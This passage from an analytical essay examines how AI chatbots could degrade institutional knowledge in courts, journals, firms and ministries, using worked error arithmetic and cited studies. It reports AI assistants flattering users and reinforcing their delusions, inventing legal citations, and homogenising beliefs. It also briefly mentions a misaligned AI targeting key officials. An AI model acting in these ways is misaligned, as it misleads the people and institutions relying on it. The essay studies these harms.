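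The researchers also couldn't just watch a participant fall ill. They would need to agree in advance when to contact the person or a doctor, and each intervention would cut short the process they were trying to measure, so the study would underestimate how bad untreated cases become. Offering evidence against a participant's central belief is also risky. Brooks had suicidal thoughts after his belief collapsed, so the team must be ready to help if a participant's belief collapses too.

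Consent is difficult because a participant may be healthy when he joins and unable to judge the risks two months later. Researchers would have to ask for consent again, and the people who withdrew might well be those who were becoming ill. *DelusionEval* found that long chat logs are also very hard to anonymise, and they contain details about relatives who never agreed to take part.

Finally, the study could affect the beliefs it measures. Weekly questions might prompt one person to reconsider an idea and another to dwell on it. Because researchers would be reading the chats, a participant who came to believe that strangers were reading them would be correct, and his psychiatrist would have to exclude that belief when assessing him for delusions.

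## Measuring harm to institutions

Weekly interviews with every official in a transport ministry would show what each one believes about a road charge, but not how good the ministry's forecasts are. The forecasts also depend on who checks the figures, who talks to whom, and what happens when someone finds a mistake, so they can get worse even as each official becomes better informed.

### What it means for an institution to know less

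An institution is worse at knowing things if the conclusions it acts on are wrong more often or stay wrong for longer. These conclusions include a court's rulings on the law and the facts, a journal's judgments about which papers are sound, a firm's sales forecasts, and a ministry's estimates of what a policy will cost.

"Delusion" applies to an institution only as a figure of speech. The clinical term describes how a person holds a belief, and a court has no strength of belief or sleep loss to measure. It could base a ruling on an invented case that none of its judges would defend. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, uses "collective delusions" for denial and wilful blindness in organisations and markets. The people in his model care now about what they expect to happen later, and they choose how to interpret and remember public signals about it. This is motivated reasoning spread through a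 group whose members could all be sane.

Researchers can measure four things without deciding whether an institution "believes" anything:

- *Accuracy* is how close its conclusions come to the truth, such as the average gap between forecast and actual costs.
- *Calibration* is how well its stated confidence matches the results. If events that a ministry calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, the ministry is overconfident.
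- *Independence of errors* is the extent to which its members make different mistakes. Old questions with known answers can show whether their errors tend to go the same way.
- *Time to correct* is how long a mistake stays in use before the institution withdraws it.

Losing independence can damage calibration even if nobody's accuracy changes. Suppose a minister's three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If they judge independently, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer is about 93% likely to be right. If all three repeat an assistant that is right 70% of the time, their unanimous answer is only 70% likely to be right. A minister who doesn't know about the assistant will be too confident in that answer.

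### Better estimates and a worse average

Suppose three officials estimate the yearly cost of a road charge, and the actual cost turns out to be 100 million. They estimate 80, 110 and 125 million, and the ministry uses the average, 105 million. If they had all first consulted the same AI assistant, and it had suggested 110 million, they might have estimated 108, 110 and 112 million.

| | Working separately | With a shared assistant |
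|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 110, 125 | 108, 110, 112 |
| Average squared error of the individuals | 375 | about 103 |
| Spread of the estimates | 350 | about 3 |
| Squared error of the group average | 25 | 100 |

The spread here is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The figures follow from an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the group average = average squared individual error − spread of estimates

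The assistant made two of the officials much more accurate and left the third unchanged. But it also removed the differences that had let a low guess offset two high ones, so the ministry's error doubled from 5 million to 10 million. A study that scored each official separately would have reported a large improvement.

A smaller spread isn't harmful in itself. If the assistant had suggested 101 and everyone had copied it, the spread would have been zero and the squared error only 1. The ministry needs to know how accurate the assistant is, which may take years to find out, but correlated errors on past questions can give an earlier warning. If 25 forecasters' errors are uncorrelated and have an expected value of zero, the expected squared error of their average is 4% of a typical individual's. If the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.25, the figure is 0.25 + 0.75/25, or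 28%, so averaging all 25 forecasts reduces the error less than averaging four independent ones would.

### An assistant that argues and one that agrees

The assistant in this example moved the officials' estimates closer together, as a chatbot that argued for one figure would. A sycophantic assistant might instead tell the first official that 80 is a sensible estimate and the third that 125 is. The estimates would then stay the same. They would still be well spread and average 105, so the identity would show no harm.

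The harm would come from a missed conversation between colleagues. Suppose the third official counted a contract twice. Without the chatbot's approval, he would have shown his working to a colleague, who would have spotted the mistake and brought his estimate down to 105. The group average would then have been about 98, with a squared error of about 3 instead of 25. To detect this harm, researchers would have to compare the ministry with a similar one where officials still check each other's work.

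Some evidence suggests that agreeable chatbots reduce this kind of friction in private life. Cheng and colleagues found that people were less willing to repair a real conflict after a sycophantic chatbot had taken their side. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, users reported that AI conversations were nearly three times less likely than social media to make them doubt their views. People prone to delusional ideas were also more likely to seek validation from AI for beliefs their social circles had dismissed (a moderate correlation of 0.37). These are users' own reports, and private quarrels differ from institutional disputes, such as those over a budget.

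Persuasive and flattering assistants call for different indicators. If a chatbot is persuading officials, their estimates are likely to vary less after it arrives, and their errors are likely to become more alike. If it is flattering them, they are likely to ask colleagues for fewer checks, change their figures less often after an objection, and take longer to correct mistakes. A real assistant could do both, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that sycophantic advice brought people with opposite leanings somewhat closer together. Meetings can also make errors more alike, especially when a senior official speaks first.

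### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best-documented examples of AI errors reaching an institution. Chatbots sometimes invent (or "hallucinate") rulings, which people then cite to judges. The lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, some 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal-technology company Vaquill (2026) reports that the total had reached 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts only American decisions involving a lawyer. It lists 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October.

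The database includes only mistakes that courts caught, so a court that never checked citations would add nothing to it, however many of its rulings relied on invented cases. The increase could reflect more false citations, more vigilant judges, or both, and nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many filings people checked. A better method would be to check every citation in a random sample of filings, then do the same for a sample of rulings to see how many false citations got through.

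The better-documented harm is the time courts and opposing lawyers lose. Judges complained to Bloomberg Government that false citations distract from the merits of a case. A federal judge in New York ordered one lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

Most of this harm seems to come from careless use rather than changed beliefs. Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, describes lawyers caught "unwittingly" citing cases that don't exist. Such a mistake ends when someone looks up the case, and the chatbot need not have changed the lawyer's opinion of her client's position.

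People without lawyers may be different. They were involved in 28 of the 50 decisions that Charlotin had listed from 9 to 23 January 2026. Some had probably just trusted a tool they didn't understand, while others may have spent months with a chatbot that told them their claim couldn't be rebutted. A ruling that records a false citation doesn't show which of these happened.

Correcting a citation may not correct the argument. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. His correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases. A researcher measuring how long a correction takes should therefore count the time until the argument is right. That is harder to judge than whether a case exists, because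 someone has to read the case.

Courts also rely on several people checking the same material, which works best if their errors are independent. Suppose each side's lawyer and the judge's clerk would each miss a false citation 20% of the time. If they check independently, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time. If they all rely on the same research tool and therefore miss the same false citations, all three will miss it 20% of the time. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading AI legal research tools. In one of the January decisions, the judge declined to punish a lawyer who had cited a non-existent case from Bloomberg Law, an established research service.

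### Papers from the careless and the convinced

Journals and preprint servers have a similar problem with unchecked text. In May 2026 arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. Examples include invented references and a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers (CERN Courier, 2026). Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

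The ban targets carelessness, so it would probably miss an author who has spent months on a worthless theory, believes it and has checked all the references. Forums have described these authors more fully than journals have. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists the typical signs: a chatbot has confirmed the breakthrough in a long discussion, the author has not published in the field, and the theory uses words such as "recursive" and "fractal". LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts the essay, bars first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Its moderators have also rejected posts because the writer seemed to be in an "LLM sycophancy trap".

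The essay warns that scientists face an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs, but it gives no count. The moderators' label is also a judgement about a piece of writing, so it can't show how firmly the author believes what they wrote.

Some authors may not believe what they send. The New York Times' *The Editor Got a Letter From ‘Dr. B.S.’* reports a flood of letters to the editor at scientific journals from people who most likely use chatbots to increase their citations. These letters also take up editors' time, but a less flattering chatbot would do little to stop someone who only wants another publication.

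Journals could distinguish careless, citation-seeking and convinced authors by recording how they respond to a specific objection. A careless author should correct or withdraw the paper, and someone chasing citations will probably move on to another journal. A convinced author is more likely to defend the claim or resubmit the paper without answering the objection. The test would misclassify some good scientists, who may rightly persist when a referee is wrong. It would also need figures from before chatbots, because strangers were sending physicists grand theories long before then.

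A journal's accuracy depends on accepting good papers as well as rejecting bad ones. The blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* predicts that AI will make many great scientists better but also bury genuine breakthroughs under poor work. An editor who rejected everything written with AI would publish fewer false theories but miss some true ones, so counting only the bad papers published would make that policy look better than it is.

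A false paper could also lead chatbots to repeat the same mistake to thousands of people who ask separate questions. Physics World describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented a disease called "bixonimania" and posted two preprints about it in 2024. Chatbots described the disease as real, even though one preprint stated that the entire paper was made up.

Not all the evidence points towards narrower thinking. De Vaan and colleagues found that papers written with AI help cited a wider range of sources, including more books (AIChE, *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, 2026). They couldn't assess whether those citations were appropriate, so the result suggests a broader search but not necessarily a more accurate one.

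### Yes men in firms and ministries

Much less evidence is available on firms and ministries, because they rarely publish their internal forecasts or say who consulted a chatbot. Experiments on AI advice provide only indirect evidence. The participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's study, for example, made decisions alone, so the study can't show how a team's errors would combine.

Economists have an older theory of how flattery makes a firm less informed. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the firm rewards them based on the supervisor's subjective judgement. A firm that needs to reward effort but has no objective measure of it has to rely on that judgement.

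Suppose a manager expects to sell 120 machines, while her analyst's research points to 100. She can't yet check the true figure, so she rates estimates more highly when they are close to her own, because she assumes a careful analyst would usually reach a similar figure. The analyst knows what she expects and reports 112. If she averages his figure with hers, she will plan for 116 machines instead of the 110 she would have planned for if he had reported 100, and she will feel that his research supports her.

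People who rate chatbot answers they can't check are in a similar position to this manager, and training on their ratings can favour agreement in the same way. But the analyst still has his own figure of 100, which a colleague might learn by asking him, while a chatbot may have no separate estimate to reveal. A chatbot can also agree with every manager in a company at once, whereas a human yes man mostly flatters his own boss.

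Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. He also expected conformity to make decisions more centralised. A firm could therefore check whether chatbots are having this effect by recording how often managers still ask for their subordinates' estimates and how often those estimates change a decision.

The trade-off between effort and honesty may be avoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz show in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both. Their result concerns an ideal contract, but it suggests that conformity depends on how a firm rewards people.

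*Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Block, 2001) argues that yes men are mainly a problem in government, because firms that rely on them lose money and tend to go bankrupt. The article, published in a journal of free-market economics, probably overstates the contrast between firms and government. A firm may wait ten years to learn whether a factory was a mistake, while a public weather service can check its forecast the next morning. An institution's time to correct an error seems to depend more on how quickly it gets feedback than on who owns it.

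A ministry could test its own assistant fairly cheaply. Officials would write a private estimate of a figure before using the assistant, another afterwards, and a third after meeting their colleagues. Some teams, chosen at random, would use an assistant instructed to look for errors in their reasoning. Once the true figures were known, the ministry could see which teams were more accurate and whether the assistant or the meeting had changed people's minds.

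### When a model learns from the people it advises

Errors can spread further if a whole population consults one model that also learns from that population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) predict that this feedback loop will eventually make a population converge on false beliefs. They use *lock-in* for a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

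In one mathematical model, users estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, every user gets a new, imperfect measurement and hears the AI's estimate, which is based on the users' own estimates. The users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, so they count their earlier opinions again. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

The outcome depends on how much weight the users and the AI give each other's stated confidence, where a weight of 1 means as much as their own. The group is certain not to settle on the truth if the number of users, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user and by the weight each user gives the AI, exceeds 1. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough. At 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so confidence grows by 21% each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. New measurements add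 only a fixed amount of confidence per round, so chance errors in the earliest measurements eventually outweigh all the later evidence, and everyone becomes more confident in a wrong number.

This threshold is less alarming than it looks, because an AI that learns from more people will probably give each of them less weight. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. If the AI gave each of 100 users a weight of only 0.01, the users would have to trust it more than themselves before the group locked in. For one user and one chatbot, the product of the two weights would have to exceed 1. This could happen with Paul if he trusts his chatbot's judgement above his own and it adopts whatever he says. The model also leaves out conversations between people and fact-checking.

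Qiu and colleagues had 100 simulated people, all played by the language model GPT-4.1 Nano, repeatedly consult an "authority" that was really summarising their own views. On each of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The topics were largely matters of judgement, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, so the simulation shows that the group's views became less diverse, but not that they became less accurate. The simulated people also received no new evidence that might have made their views diverge.

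The evidence from real users is mixed. One study analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year, concentrating on concepts related to morality, politics and religion. The variety of these concepts in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a newer version of a model. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after a switch, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

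Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. People can also write about fewer subjects without agreeing more about them. To test lock-in properly, researchers would need to track what people believe about questions with known answers and whether they still change their minds given new evidence.

### A deluded person in an important job

Institutions can suffer all of these harms without anyone becoming ill. *Manipulating Minds* (Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, examined what could happen to national security if chatbots made people delusional. It started from a small set of cases, 49 according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*, and considered accidental reinforcement of delusions, deliberate attacks, and a future AI system with seriously harmful goals.

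*Manipulating Minds* concludes that accidental cases are likely to remain limited in scale and unlikely to cluster among people who could affect national security. Treyger and colleagues are more concerned about an adversary, or a badly misaligned AI, targeting particular people or groups. They describe the case evidence as sparse and uneven, so their conclusions are judgements about scenarios rather than estimates of frequency.

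Suppose that 1 adult in 10,000 develops a chatbot-reinforced delusion each year, and that 10 of a ministry's 5,000 employees can each authorise something dangerous alone. If cases occur by chance, the ministry has about a 39% chance of at least one in a year, but only a 0.1% chance of one among those ten. An attacker who could choose targets would focus on those employees.

The number of deluded employees would be a poor measure of the danger to the ministry. The ministry would learn more by finding out which decisions one person can make alone and how soon colleagues would notice if that person's judgement failed. Requiring a second signature would help, though less if both people had asked the same assistant about the decision.
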